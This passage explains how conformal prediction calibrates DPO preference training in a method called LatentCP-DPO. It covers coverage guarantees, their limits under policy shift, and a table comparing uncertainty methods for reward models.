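Conformal methods set a threshold using held-out labels, so they can give a guarantee even when the model's own probabilities are wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply this idea to preference training. For pairs of responses, the calibration works as follows:

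1. Train a pilot policy with DPO on part of the labeled data.
2. Score each comparison in a separate calibration set by −log p, where p is the probability that the pilot gave to the observed vote. A surprising vote has a high score.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, as the threshold. The developer chooses γ, the acceptable share of misses.
4. For a new pair, keep every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

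With 999 calibration votes and γ = 10%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 1.3, the prediction set includes any outcome with a predicted probability of at least 27%. A pair with a mean of 90% gets the set {A}, while the 70–30 pair gets {A, B}.

If the new comparison comes from the same source as the calibration comparisons, its score is equally likely to take any position among the 1,000, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. In that case, the set contains the actual vote. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration comparisons and the new one would not change their joint probability.

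The 90% coverage is an average over all pairs. If four fifths of the pairs are chat questions with 97.5% coverage, coverage on the rest could be only 60%. The guarantee also doesn't improve the ranking of cases. With this score, the prediction set includes both outcomes exactly when the pair's mean is close enough to 50%, so the method only calibrates the mean-only rule. If a developer built the score from an uncertainty head instead, the guarantee would still hold, but a poor head would produce larger sets.

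To train a policy, Liu and colleagues need a bound on the true share of people who prefer A, not just a prediction of the next vote. Suppose the prediction sets miss at most γ = 5% of all votes. Then at most 20% of pairs can have more than 25% of their votes fall outside the set, because otherwise total misses would exceed 5%. The method therefore assumes that at least 75% of people prefer A when the set is {A}, and this is wrong for at most 20% of pairs. When the set is {A, B}, any share remains possible.

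This result needs only single votes, but it doesn't contradict the proof that single votes can't identify a concentration. It puts an upper limit on how often the assumed range is wrong but doesn't establish how the shares vary within that range. It also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. If the model's probabilities were off by five percentage points on average, the 20% limit would double to 40%.

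The final policy trains on new, unlabeled pairs and is optimized for the worst-case share in each range. The best prediction is therefore 75% for a pair with the set {A}, even if everyone prefers A, and 50% for a pair with both outcomes, even if 70% of people prefer A. This prevents extreme predictions, but the developer's settings determine the cap, much as λ does in a prior penalty. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting bias can persist however many unlabeled pairs the policy trains on.

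The measured benefit was small. Qwen3-8B was trained on rankings of six responses, and prediction sets were compared by how many of the 720 possible rankings they contained at the same target coverage. The sets were 2.8% smaller on average than with ordinary DPO. Accuracy on pairs was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO.

Policy training can break the coverage guarantee because the new policy generates responses unlike those in the calibration set. If 25% of votes on these responses have scores above the old threshold, coverage falls from 90% to 75%, and the method doesn't detect the change. LatentCP-DPO avoids this problem during training by using a fixed set of responses, and leaves responses generated during training to future work.

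A developer can restore the guarantee by freezing the new policy and collecting fresh votes on its responses. If the system picks the best of 64 responses, the calibration set must contain responses picked the same way. With 999 votes, the actual coverage would usually be within two points of 90%.

For a reward model, a reasonable combination is a last-layer Laplace approximation to measure how much relevant data the model has, and fresh votes to set the threshold for deferral. Bootstrap distillation is worth the extra training computation if the features themselves are uncertain and the finished system must run in one pass.

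| Method | Source of the spread | Extra cost | With more data | Under domain shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained ensemble | Differences between trained models | A full model per member | Should shrink where the data settle the answer | Often widens, but misses shared errors |
| Small heads on one trunk | Differences between heads | Low | May level off if a penalty keeps the heads apart | Misses changes that the shared features hide |
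| Last-layer Laplace | Range of last-layer weights that fit the data | One matrix calculation | Shrinks | Widens for feature differences absent from training |
| Bootstrap distillation | Disagreement between models trained on subsets | Several training runs, then one pass | Shrank in image tests | Ranked unfamiliar images well |
| Prompt distillation | Sensitivity to wording | Many prompts in training, then one pass | Need not shrink | Can mistake ignorance for noise |
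| ETN | Concentration target set by the developer | A small module and some labels | Target stays fixed | Ranks well, but the scale is arbitrary |
| Kernel variance | Distance from training examples | One pass over the examples and a matrix calculation | Shrinks, even if the model is still wrong | Rises if the features reveal the change |
| Conformal threshold | Errors on held-out votes | Fresh votes after each policy change | Threshold becomes more precise | Guarantee no longer holds |
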